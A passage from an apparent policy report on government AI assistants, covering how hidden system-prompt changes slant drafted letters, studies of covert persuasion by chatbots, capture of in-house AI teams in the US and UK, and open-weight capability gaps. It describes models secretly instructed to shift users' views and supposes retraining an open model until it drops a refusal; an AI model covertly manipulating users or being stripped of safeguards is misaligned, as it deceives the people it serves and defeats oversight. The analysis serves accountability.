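| New sentence in the prompt | Accepts the landlord's letter | €450, with a statement that the cut was correct | Leaves it out |
| Guidance note removed | Asks for a signed lease | Nothing until the lease arrives | Explains how to appeal |
| Smaller default model | Accepts the landlord's letter | Nothing, because it restores the benefit from July | Explains how to appeal |

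An experienced caseworker would probably notice that the paragraph on appeals was missing and put it back. The request for a lease is harder to catch, because it agrees with every document the official can find. It also harms Ms Brandt the most, since the lease doesn't exist. The wrong date may be unintentional. A manager might have changed the model to save money, and would learn of the error only if enough claimants complained.

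In its guide for French officials, DINUM asks them to keep a record when AI has helped with an important decision, such as refusing a claim. The record should name the tool and give the result it proposed, the decision and the reasons. That would help Ms Brandt if she challenged the letter, because it would show what the official had relied on. But DINUM doesn't list the system prompt, the documents retrieved or the version of the model, so in all three cases the file would name the same assistant and contain a plausible draft.

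### Changing the draft or changing the official's mind

The evidence is mixed on whether a slanted assistant also changes its users' opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 Americans to act as a mayor and divide money among four public services. Participants discussed their plans with GPT-3.5 and could then revise their allocations. For some participants, the model had hidden liberal or conservative instructions. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more, while Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points.

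About 54 per cent of participants given a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and the researchers found no sign that recognising it reduced its effect. The sample for that comparison was small, so they may have missed a slight benefit from awareness.

Velez and colleagues found a much weaker effect in ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, they used the system prompt to instruct the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Over eight weeks, attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

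Part of the problem was that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After the first five weeks, the researchers began adding an economics story and suggested topics to the service, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered an argument. Even people who had more conversations on the subject didn't shift their views further. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

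This is good evidence against the fear that a hidden instruction would gradually convert a whole civil service, but it is less reassuring about the letters and briefings that civil servants produce. A slanted assistant would probably change what a ministry writes well before it changed what its officials believe. A housing official asks about housing policy every day because that is her job, so the instruction has far more chances to influence her work. And if she sends the assistant's draft, the administrator doesn't need to persuade her of anything. Fisher and colleagues' budget task is closer to that situation, though it used an old model and a single session.

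### Who may read the logs

To find out why Ms Brandt got the wrong letter, an auditor would need the question and the answer, the prompt in force that day, the passages retrieved, the model's fingerprint and anything the filter removed. A manager who wants to monitor staff needs only names, questions and times. A system can easily keep enough for surveillance but too little for an audit, and many ordinary chat histories probably do.

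An official who doubts an instruction may first ask the assistant whether the minister has the legal power to give it. If her manager can search the assistant's logs, he may learn of her doubts before she has decided whether to raise them. Officials who expect this will stop asking, or will ask a consumer chatbot at home, where the ministry's information is less safe. Either response weakens the check that officials provide when they are free to object.

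French guidance covers the records officials should keep in more detail than who may read the records the system keeps about them. The five principles in DINUM's guide cover responsibility, data protection, transparency, ethical and economical use, and training, but none specifies who may read the Assistant's logs. The Région académique Île-de-France charter lists among the Assistant's features a conversation history that lets users continue earlier exchanges, but it doesn't specify whether managers or DINUM can open it. The charter does remind staff that misconduct at work can lead to disciplinary action.

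European data protection law gives officials some protection because logs linked to named accounts are personal data. The operator needs a lawful purpose for keeping them, and an official can ask for a copy of her own. But the law does not clearly settle whether "checking the quality of answers" allows a head of department to read a subordinate's questions. A published list of the people with access, and a log of each time they used it, would settle this more directly.

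### What a vendor's customer already controls

An administration can do all of this without hosting the model itself. Neumann and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which the developer's instructions come first, then those of the organisation deploying the model, then the user's. A government that rents an assistant is the deploying organisation, which usually gives it enough control to steer the answers. DINUM's guide notes that some French administrations may buy paid versions of ChatGPT or Claude. A ministry using either could produce the letter that omits the appeal paragraph or the letter that demands a lease. If the vendor offered a cheaper model, the ministry could probably also produce the letter with the wrong date by switching to it.

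Self-hosting gives the administrator the top position as well, and the team can combine all these controls with retrained weights. When a vendor hosts the system, a court or parliamentary inquiry could later ask the vendor for any copies it kept of the prompts and requests, and compare them with the ministry's records. On a self-hosted system, the only copies are those the administrator chose to keep.

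Many more people can notice a change to a public chatbot than to either arrangement. In February 2025, an update to Grok's prompt briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Users of X, Musk's social network, discovered the change, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and Grok's developer blamed an employee. In July, users also noticed that Grok had shifted to the right after new instructions told it to assume that some information from the media was biased, Fortune (2025) reported. The New York Times could reconstruct the effect of such changes because it had the old prompts and could ask the model its own questions.

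Velez and colleagues argue that independent audits could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in a chatbot's answers. Such audits work when auditors can question the chatbot themselves. But only people with an account can use a ministry's internal assistant, and an official who published its answers to show that they had changed might breach her duty of confidentiality.

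## When political leaders take over in-house AI teams

Very few people can rewrite an assistant's instructions or change its documents. In August 2025 the US Army's chatbot, CamoGPT, had 75,000 users and a team of eight (Comanse, *Army Intelligence*, 2025). Such a team takes orders from superiors who ultimately answer to politicians. In a democracy it should, because an elected government is entitled to direct its own software developers. The danger is capture, meaning that leaders control a team so completely that nobody left in it can question an improper order.

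### How a team changes hands

Leaders can start by replacing a team's manager. The manager sets priorities, decides whom to promote and chooses which objections to pass upwards, so a new one can redirect everyone below. In early 2025 the new US administration put Stephen Ehikian, who had helped build two AI companies, in charge of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the federal government. He said he wasn't "formally" part of DOGE but believed in its mission, according to Washington Technology's *Stephen Ehikian says GSA is primed for a ‘build back’ phase* (2025). Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, took over GSA's technology arm, Technology Transformation Services (TTS).

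Dismissals remove people who might object and warn those who remain. New employees are the easiest to dismiss. Many of the AI specialists the Biden administration had recruited were still on probation in February 2025, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). An AI team that one government builds in a hurry may therefore be easy for the next to dismantle. Contractors are even easier to remove, since an agency can let their contracts lapse. Five of the eight people on the CamoGPT team were contractors.

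Political leaders can achieve much the same through the budget, without dismissing anyone. In February 2025, GSA staff learned that they should expect the agency to halve its budget and workforce. Eight days later, according to a campaign group's timeline, the Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown General Services Administration* (2026), DOGE put a one-dollar spending limit on the payment cards of all GSA employees and contractors. Developers who need special permission to pay for a test server will tend to work on projects that can get it.

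Leaders can also bring a unit under their own office. On his first day back in power, President Trump signed an order that turned the US Digital Service, a White House team that helped agencies improve their technology, into DOGE. Fortune (2025) reported that many insiders found the change jarring and disappointing. The change also let the administration argue that DOGE, as an arm of the Executive Office of the President, was exempt from public records laws, according to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*. In March 2025, a judge ordered DOGE to start handing over records anyway. In France, DINUM already works for the prime minister, so turning it into Ariane will increase its powers without bringing it any closer to politicians.

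The least conspicuous method is to give an existing tool a new task. The tool has already passed its security checks, and there may be no purchase or announcement to attract attention. The engineers may still object. 404 Media's *Things are going to get intense* quotes a recorded meeting about changes to Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, that would help identify people and detect fraud. TTS employees called the task illegal. Shedd answered that the government should try to get consent but should "still push forward and see what we can do". Such objections are possible only while people who understand both the system and the law still work at the agency.

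### GSAi, from test bed to staff chatbot

10x, a small innovation team at GSA, built the agency's chatbot to find out whether AI was useful to the government. It was originally called the 10x AI Sandbox. Skinner writes in *On GSAi* (2025) that he began working on it in November 2023. That roughly agrees with a GSA spokesperson's statement, which Larkin reports in *100 Days of DOGE* (2025), that the chatbot was in development for 18 months under President Biden.

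The project's code page, GSA's *10x AI Sandbox*, describes software based on Open WebUI, a free chat interface. Users could combine a model with a system prompt and their own documents, then try the result on real government work before their agency bought anything.

About 150 GSA employees piloted an AI chatbot in February 2025. According to WIRED's reporting, as summarised in *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025), DOGE greatly accelerated the release of the tool, now called GSAi, and extended it to around 1,500 employees in early March. Later that month, GSA opened it to all its staff, more than 10,000 people.

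GSAi offered two proprietary models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, and one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.2. GSA accessed the models through a managed service, according to FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*, so it probably didn't host even Llama. An official said GSA had wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor. The agency controlled the software around the models and could choose among them, but it held the weights of at most one of them, Llama.

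The new leadership mainly changed the tool's purpose. Skinner quotes a colleague whose aim in using the sandbox was not to show "that AI is great for everything". Under Shedd, the tool became part of an "AI-first strategy" in which automation would make up for lost staff, according to BGR's *DOGE might replace some government workers with AI* (2025), which summarises reporting by The Atlantic. Shedd talked of using AI to write code across the government, analyse contracts and automate GSA's finance work.

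The tool was far from capable of this. At a staff demonstration, Ehikian asked it to write a website, and it produced a page headed "Welcome to Our Company" that, according to Skinner, didn't comply with federal law. One employee told WIRED that the tool was about as good as an intern. The models had no access to GSA's knowledge bases, and a memo told users not to enter internal information. GSA said the tool was not meant for official decisions.

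Skinner is a hostile source. GSA had dismissed him, and he believes that DOGE wanted to take people out of decisions about public spending. His evidence doesn't establish that. His narrower claim, that nobody from the new administration wrote any of the code, fits GSA's own account that TTS and IT staff helped build the chatbot. DOGE could take credit for the chatbot and set its direction without needing the skills to build one.

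GSA logged employees' prompts but did not treat the conversations as federal records. Managers might therefore have been able to read past prompts, but the agency accepted no duty to preserve the conversations for later investigators. There is no public evidence that anyone used the logs against an employee, or that the new leaders gave GSAi political instructions.

### The closure of 18F

Shedd emailed staff on Saturday 1 March 2025 to announce that GSA was closing 18F, a team within TTS that helped other agencies build websites and buy software. He sent the email at one in the morning, and the team had about 90 people, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). He called 18F "non-critical" and cited "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in the administration and the agency, as quoted in Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*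 (2025). Musk had posted weeks earlier that the team had been "deleted", FedScoop noted.

GSA had already dismissed more than 1,000 employees in February. According to FedScoop, Shedd then told the remaining TTS staff that he would halve the organisation and limit it to work that law or policy required, that met the administration's definition of critical, and that GSA's leaders had prioritised in line with the administration's priorities. An inspector general later found that TTS had lost 67 per cent of its staff since late January, and a court order led GSA to drop a further round of layoffs, according to Briefly's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order*.

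The administration could cite a lawful purpose. The president had ordered agencies to shrink, GSA was cutting consulting it considered non-essential, and a smaller workforce could reasonably use a tool that saved time. After leaving the agency, Ehikian described the cuts as a restructuring that let the team "build it back the way they want".

Former employees gave a different account in May 2025, when 80 of them appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' complaints about dismissal. They argued that Musk and DOGE had unlawfully targeted 18F and that the administration had not followed the required procedures (Heckman, 2025, *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE*). Musk's post is evidence that somebody had singled the team out, but it doesn't prove that the motive was unlawful.

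Whatever the motive for the cuts, GSA lost people who could explain its chatbot's weaknesses. Brookings argues that the cuts made federal AI adoption harder, and that fear of surveillance and job losses may have led remaining staff to resist useful tools. Ehikian claimed that half of GSA's employees used GSAi every day, which would suggest that fear did not keep them from using it, but FedScoop could not determine how he had arrived at the figure.

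### USAi and the order to drop Claude

GSA turned the prototype into a government-wide service, USAi, which began in August 2025 as a free six-month trial with separate environments for participating agencies. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* lists system prompts, guardrails and role-based access among the features its team added. GSA also promised dashboards and usage analytics in its launch statement. The central team therefore has at least some influence over other agencies' instructions, permissions and usage data.

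More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to a GSA official cited by MeriTalk (2026). The service stopped being free around the start of September, and agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their use (Will, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, 2026). In late October, a GSA official described a transition from small pilots to broader "operational use" (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, 2026). GSA also appears to have kept its internal assistant, which it was calling GSA Chat in March 2026.

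Politics affected USAi most clearly on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order followed an unusually public clash over AI safeguards, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). GSA announced the same day that it was removing the company from USAi and its main purchasing schedule. GSA's head, Edward Forst, said the agency stood with the president "in rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security".

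A court suspended the president's directive on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic's models (GSA, 2026). On 27 August a judge permanently barred the government from enforcing its measures against the company, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

Because so many agencies shared one platform, GSA could remove a supplier from all of them without persuading each IT department. Sharing a platform also made the decision easy to see and reverse. Holding the weights would not have protected the agencies, because a president who can order officials to stop using a rented model can also order them to stop using one on their own machines.

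### CamoGPT and the search for diversity material

The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center built CamoGPT for ordinary work such as translation and writing training programmes, and first deployed it in 2024. The Air Force had a similar tool, NIPRGPT. On 27 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the defence secretary to eliminate policies promoting what it called "un-American, divisive, discriminatory, radical, extremist, and irrational theories" about race and gender. The Army command that trains soldiers then used CamoGPT to look for such material.

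WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials* cites an internal memo saying that Army officials were using CamoGPT to review policies, programmes and publications for references to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. A spokesman for their command confirmed it.

An official at the centre told WIRED that CamoGPT was running on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3. He called Llama 3.3 "expendable", because the team could replace it with a better model. By August the team was hosting models from companies including Meta, Google and Mistral, and one of its engineers said that the team didn't train any models itself. So the review most probably used Llama 3.3 as Meta had published it, although the memo, as WIRED describes it, doesn't name the model.

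The same engineer, Captain Aidan Doyle, would not discuss how the training command was using CamoGPT, but said that to search documents with it, he would put them all in one collection for retrieval and ask questions about them. "We're competing with 'control+F' in Adobe Acrobat," he said, meaning an ordinary word search. WIRED inferred that officials were probably looking for terms such as "dignity" and "respect".

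A language model can do more with an order this vague than a word search can. A search for "diversity" misses a lesson on fair treatment that never uses the word, but a model may still flag it. The model may also flag a history of racial segregation as ideology, or miss a passage if the retrieval step doesn't find it. The Army has not published how many documents CamoGPT flagged, how often it was wrong, or how carefully anyone checked the results. The Air Force removed material about the Tuskegee Airmen, a famous all-Black unit, from basic training but quickly restored it after a public outcry. Nothing links that decision to AI, but it suggests how far anxious officials may go in following a broad order.

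People can reasonably disagree about whether this was political misuse. On one reading, it was ordinary democratic control. Voters had elected a president who opposed diversity programmes, he issued a public order, and the Army carried it out with the tools it had. The content of military training is a policy matter, and officials who hid documents from the search would have been obstructing a lawful instruction. A later president could use the same software to find and restore what was missing, if the Army had kept copies.

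On the other reading, the administration turned a neutral office tool into a means of enforcing one party's views on race and gender. The order treated contested ideas as un-American, and the software let a few people apply that judgement to far more text than they could have read. In Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that AI could let new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly, but warn that a single prompt change could also redirect welfare programmes to benefit one group at another's expense.

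An order to an in-house AI team can be judged partly by where its authority came from, whether outsiders could see and challenge it, and whether it concerned the government's own policies or somebody's personal opinions. On the public evidence, the Army's use of CamoGPT was closer to lawful direction. The order was public, the Army acknowledged its review, and the search covered training materials rather than soldiers' private beliefs. Objections that the policy is wrong or unlawful concern the order itself and would apply equally if clerks had done the searching. But the software's speed and reach leave less time to challenge an order before officials have carried it out.

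### Reported monitoring at the Environmental Protection Agency

A search for disloyal employees would be much harder to defend. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency had told managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor staff communications, including on Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The appointees reportedly added that DOGE's team would look for employees whose work did not fit the administration's goals.

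Two unnamed people with knowledge of the appointees' comments gave this account. A third source familiar with the agency said staff had "been told they are looking for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language". All three were describing what officials had said, and Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used the AI.

After publication, the EPA acknowledged that it was interested in using AI to run the agency more efficiently, but denied using it for the personnel decisions it was making "in concert with DOGE". It did not say whether AI was monitoring staff. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not answer Reuters' questions. Larkin cites a separate Guardian report that organisations working with the EPA had warned their own staff that an AI tool was monitoring meetings and calls with the agency.

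Nobody has publicly identified the model. A different source told Reuters that DOGE had "heavily" deployed Musk's Grok model to help cut the government, but Reuters could not establish how it was used. This is not evidence that Grok or any open-weight model read EPA messages.

If the account is accurate, the monitoring for hostile language was partisan. An agency can check work accounts for leaks or harassment, and managers can act against an employee who refuses a lawful instruction. But a scientist who criticises Musk in a message to a colleague has not refused an instruction, and Musk held no elected office. US law also forbids personnel decisions based on political affiliation. The search for people whose work didn't fit the administration's mission is harder to judge, because "didn't fit" might have meant anything from neglecting duties to disagreeing in private.

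The threat could have worked even if the software did not exist. One manager reportedly told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Nearly 600 EPA employees were already on leave, so staff had reason to take the warning seriously.

### Britain's Incubator for AI

The UK's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) is a fairly close equivalent to the teams at GSA. The government announced it in November 2023 as a small group of technical experts in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its first director also ran the data science team at 10 Downing Street. After the 2024 election, the new government moved i.AI to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and in January 2025 it made the unit part of an enlarged Government Digital Service. Neither move needed an act of parliament, so ministers can quite easily move such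 a unit closer to the centre of power or further from it.

British ministers have less control over who works in in-house AI teams. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to select people on merit, through fair and open competition. It also bars special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees, from managing civil servants, so a British counterpart of Shedd could not have dismissed the engineers as a special adviser. The recruitment rules allow exceptions, including for some temporary posts, and a unit that needs scarce specialists quickly has a reason to use those exceptions.

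The civil service code gives i.AI's permanent staff a way to challenge improper instructions, and after a qualifying period they can claim unfair dismissal. A department's most senior official can also refuse to approve public spending she considers improper until the minister gives a written direction, which the government normally publishes.

American staff also had formal protections, as the 18F appeal shows, but these did not keep the team open during the case. British rules do more to prevent a political appointee from taking direct charge of a team, but they would be less useful against a change to an assistant's system prompt, which costs nothing and so needs no spending approval. If nobody outside the team can see the prompt, the protection depends on a team member being willing to complain. British ministers can close a unit too, though its civil servants would have a better chance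 of moving to other government jobs.

### Whether open weights made it easier

Leaders needed control of the team or the platform far more often than they needed open weights. The table also includes a case in which DOGE staff reportedly used Llama 2 to sort federal workers' replies to a resignation offer.

| Act | Model | Whether open weights made it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding GSAi and changing its purpose | Two Claude models and Llama 3.2 | No; leaders controlled the team, and most of the models were proprietary |
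| Removing Anthropic from USAi | Claude | No; GSA controlled the platform |
| Searching Army training materials | Probably Llama 3.3 70B | Somewhat; the Army could do it without involving a vendor |
| Monitoring EPA staff, if it happened | Unknown | Impossible to tell |
| Sorting replies to the resignation offer | Reportedly Llama 2 | Somewhat; staff could do it privately on a local machine |

Even for the Army, open weights were more convenient than necessary. A proprietary model under contract could have searched the same documents, and the vendor would probably not have objected. By hosting the model itself, the Army did not have to explain the task to a company that might later have found the news embarrassing. It also did not have to ignore the developer's wishes, because Meta had already opened its Llama models to US defence agencies in November 2024.

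Open weights would matter more if leaders wanted something that a model refused to do. Suppose officials asked an assistant to rank employees by political loyalty and it declined. If the model were proprietary, they would have to reword the request, find another supplier or persuade the vendor to change the model, whereas with open weights they could retrain it until it complied. None of the American cases is known to have involved this. The officials changed people, purposes and access, but they have not been shown to have changed the values the developers gave the models.

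One reason may be that retraining takes specialists, and the administration was dismissing many of its own. Cuts that remove potential objectors also remove people who could make a model more obedient. This is a weak safeguard, because leaders can hire a contractor, and a small adapter takes only a few people to train. It also disappears if a government rebuilds its technical staff on short contracts, because leaders would then have specialists who depend on them for their next job.

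## What governments give up in capability

The companies with the most capable models don't publish the weights, so a government that insists on running its own copy of a model has to accept a weaker one. How much weaker depends partly on which countries' models it is willing to use. The difference hardly matters for some work, but officials will notice it in other work and may turn to a consumer chatbot that the government doesn't control.

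### Months and points

An open-weight model's capability lag is how many months earlier the best closed models reached the same level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates this lag from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index.

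Epoch calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the highest-scoring open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index. If the open model beat the older closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months on this generous test and six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

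Epoch AI measured the gap in points directly, by subtracting the best open score from the best overall score on each day. The average difference was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. In October 2025, it had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The earlier lag was an average since January 2023, so the rise from three months to four is only weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

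The gap in points between open and closed models can change independently of the gap in months. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, 6.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap widened to 7.8 points. Kimi's lag in time grew by only those three days, because it is counted from the date in 2025 when closed models passed Kimi's level, and the new release didn't change that date.

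The number of months that a gap in scores represents also depends on how fast the leading models improve. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem in writing before answering). Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. A gap of 8 points represents about seven months of progress at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one. The seven-month figure is close to the result of Epoch's stricter test, so six months is probably a better guide for a ministry than four.

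The lag may be longer than six months. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because developers of open models work harder at improving scores on public ones. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, measured from when a closed model first reached a given score to when an open model did. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Part of the lag on private tests may be artificial, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose installations can have faults that lower the scores.

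Later measurements cover particular skills. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind in hacking and related cyber tasks. Its unpublished tests of earlier open models had found a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber tasks in October 2026 and about seven months for a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Top scores on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. When a skill improves this quickly, a model seven months behind could fail a large share of the tasks that the best model gets right.

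### Whose weights a government accepts

These figures are all for the best open-weight model from any country, which in 2026 has usually been a Chinese one. A government that rules out Chinese weights because of their political slant or for security reasons faces a longer lag. The US Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) says the department's in-house chatbot had "never loaded nor accessed nation state actor LLMs". This presumably meant models from rival states, so it would have excluded the strongest open-weight models of the time.

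Epoch's scores allow rough estimates for governments with different rules. The table compares scores directly, without Epoch's allowance for uncertainty.

| Weights the government accepts | Example | Closed model that had already scored higher | Lag at release | Lag later on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including Chinese | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months | 6 months in May 2026 |
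| American | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | 8 months | 17 months in May 2026 |
| European | Mistral Large 2, November 2024 version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 5 months | 16 months in October 2025 |
| Fully open | Apertus, September 2025 | No index score | About two years, by one developer's estimate | Unknown |

The American and European figures in the last column are probably too high for late 2026. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, but it has no index score, and NVIDIA and Mistral have newer models too. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135 to 148, a range equivalent to about 11 months of progress at the recent pace.

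A reasonable guess is that a government willing to use Chinese weights is about half a year behind, and one that accepts only American or European weights is behind by a year or a little more. The estimate for Apertus is for its first release, and version 1.5 may have narrowed the gap. Even so, the governments that can learn most about how their model was trained give up the most capability.

The last column also shows how quickly an installed model ages. The gpt-oss model was eight months behind when it was new and more than twice that by the following May. If a ministry replaces its model once a year, the model's lag will average six months more than it was on arrival. Replacing it more often means repeating the security checks, any retraining and the tests for political slant.

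### The computers a large model needs

The best open-weight models are also large, so a government needs expensive machines to run them. Epoch lists the version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 behind the company's hosted service as 397B-A17B, meaning it has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them to produce each token.

Stored at 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the model needs 397 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's H100, a common accelerator (a chip designed for AI calculations), has 80 gigabytes. Five of them would hold the weights with 3 gigabytes to spare, too little for the text of every conversation in progress, which the chips must also store. Servers with these chips usually have eight, for a total of 640 gigabytes, which leaves 243 for conversations. The model uses only 17 billion weights per token, which makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may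 require a different selection.

At 16 bits, the same model needs 794 gigabytes, more than one such server has. At 4 bits, it needs about 199 gigabytes and would fit on three accelerators. But heavier rounding makes a model less accurate and can bring back behaviour that retraining had removed, as Perplexity found with its version of R1. Moonshot's original Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights. At 8 bits, its weights alone would need 13 accelerators, so it would take two servers.

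One server might be enough for a ministry's trial, but not for a whole civil service. Suppose 100,000 officials each ask ten questions a day and receive answers of 500 tokens. That comes to 500 million tokens a day, or about 17,400 a second over eight hours. If a server could produce 3,000 tokens a second across all users, the government would need six servers, with 48 accelerators in total, before allowing for busy hours. The real rate could be well above or below that, depending on the software and the length of the documents. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the government would need five times as many servers.

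A government can fail to get this hardware even when it has the money. In November 2024 Amanda Bullock, who led AI work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said "the compute is not there", referring to both the laboratory's own supercomputers and what commercial suppliers could offer (DefenseScoop, *How things are going with the Air Force's experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*). Renting has not solved the problem. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that limits on computing capacity would be difficult to overcome and that the department had to choose models of the right size for each job. This favors using small models wherever they are good enough, and small models are also the easiest to self-host.

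### What French testers made of a weaker tool

France's trial of its Mistral-powered Assistant is the best available evidence of how officials respond to a domestic tool that they don't consider the best. The model is proprietary, so the trial doesn't test open weights, but the model lags behind the leading models in a similar way. The French agreement sets Mistral Medium 3 as the minimum version, though DINUM may well have used a later one. Medium 3 scored 134.2 in Epoch's October 2025 figures, and OpenAI's o1-mini, released eight months earlier than Medium 3, scored higher.

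In a DITP survey of testers at the economy and justice ministries, 57 per cent said other generative AI tools met their needs better than the Assistant. One tester found ChatGPT's answers fuller and better structured, and the Assistant's sometimes rather short. Yet 56 per cent said the Assistant had led them to use non-sovereign tools such as ChatGPT less often at work. Three quarters considered it useful for their job, and 65 per cent would recommend it to a colleague.

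These answers suggest that an official tool doesn't have to be the best one to attract users. But testers were describing their own behaviour to an administration that wanted them to stop using foreign chatbots, so the 56 per cent may be too high. The sample was also unusual, since 86 per cent were in the most senior of the three civil service grades and only a fifth were new to generative AI. Officials who have never used ChatGPT would have less to compare the Assistant with.

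DITP also ran an experiment with about 30 volunteers. Half answered a chain of emails unaided, then used the Assistant to summarise a six-page document. The others summarised the document unaided and used the Assistant for the emails. Two independent markers scored the results out of 20.

| Task | Average time without the Assistant | With it | Average mark without the Assistant | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
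| Reply to emails | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summary of a document | 33 minutes | 28 minutes | 14.15 | 15.43 |

Each average comes from roughly 15 people, and for each task one group had help and a different group did not. A few fast writers in one group could therefore explain much of the two-minute saving on emails. DITP warns against generalising the results to the whole civil service. The experiment also had no group using ChatGPT, so it offers some evidence of what officials gain from the Assistant but none of what they lose by not having a better one.

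### Shadow AI

Civil servants who use AI tools without their employer's approval rarely mean any harm. An official with an hour to summarise a long report finds that the ministry's assistant keeps missing the main point, so she pastes the text into the chatbot on her phone. The foreign company that runs the chatbot now has the report, and the chatbot's system prompt and training shape the summary. The ministry has no log of this, and its careful choice of weights, hosting and documents has no effect on the summary she uses.

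This practice, known as shadow AI, could involve up to 40 per cent of French public officials, according to *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from a September 2025 study of local authority staff by an association of senior local government managers, so it may not hold for ministries. Cunéo and colleagues list the risks as data leaks, unreliable decisions and unequal treatment of both officials and the public. They recommend giving all public officials a secure general-purpose tool, which France has since begun to do.

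Suppose officials put six questions in ten to a self-hosted assistant and the other four to consumer chatbots. The government then fully controls 60 per cent of its AI use and has no control over the rest. A better rented model that attracted nine questions in ten would give the government less control over each answer but cover more of them. The better choice depends on what the government fears. The rented model under a strict contract may be safer if the main worry is leaks of confidential files, but the self-hosted one still has the advantage if the worry is that a foreign vendor will cut off access.

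A ban such as the one France announced in June 2026 can block ChatGPT on office computers, but not on an official's own phone. The French survey suggests that a decent alternative can reduce at least some of the use that a ban can't prevent. An administrator who wants to steer officials politically also has a reason to dislike outside chatbots, because they make it easier to notice when the government's assistant leaves something out. Officials can compare the two by asking a general question that contains no confidential text, and a sensible policy on shadow AI would allow this.

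### Why the US Air Force closed NIPRGPT

The Air Force Research Laboratory launched the chatbot NIPRGPT in June 2024 on the Pentagon's network for unclassified information. In its launch statement, the laboratory called it a "critical bridge" for use while larger commercial tools went through security checks. According to a Nordot news article that month, NIPRGPT ran open-source models hosted by the laboratory, which did no training of its own. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reported that the models later included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, so by the end NIPRGPT probably used a mix of open and proprietary models.

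The laboratory never expected to keep up with industry. Bullock said in November 2024 that her team hoped commercial tools would "vastly surpass" NIPRGPT. As users became more enthusiastic, they asked for better features, and the team often told them that a commercial product already had what they needed.

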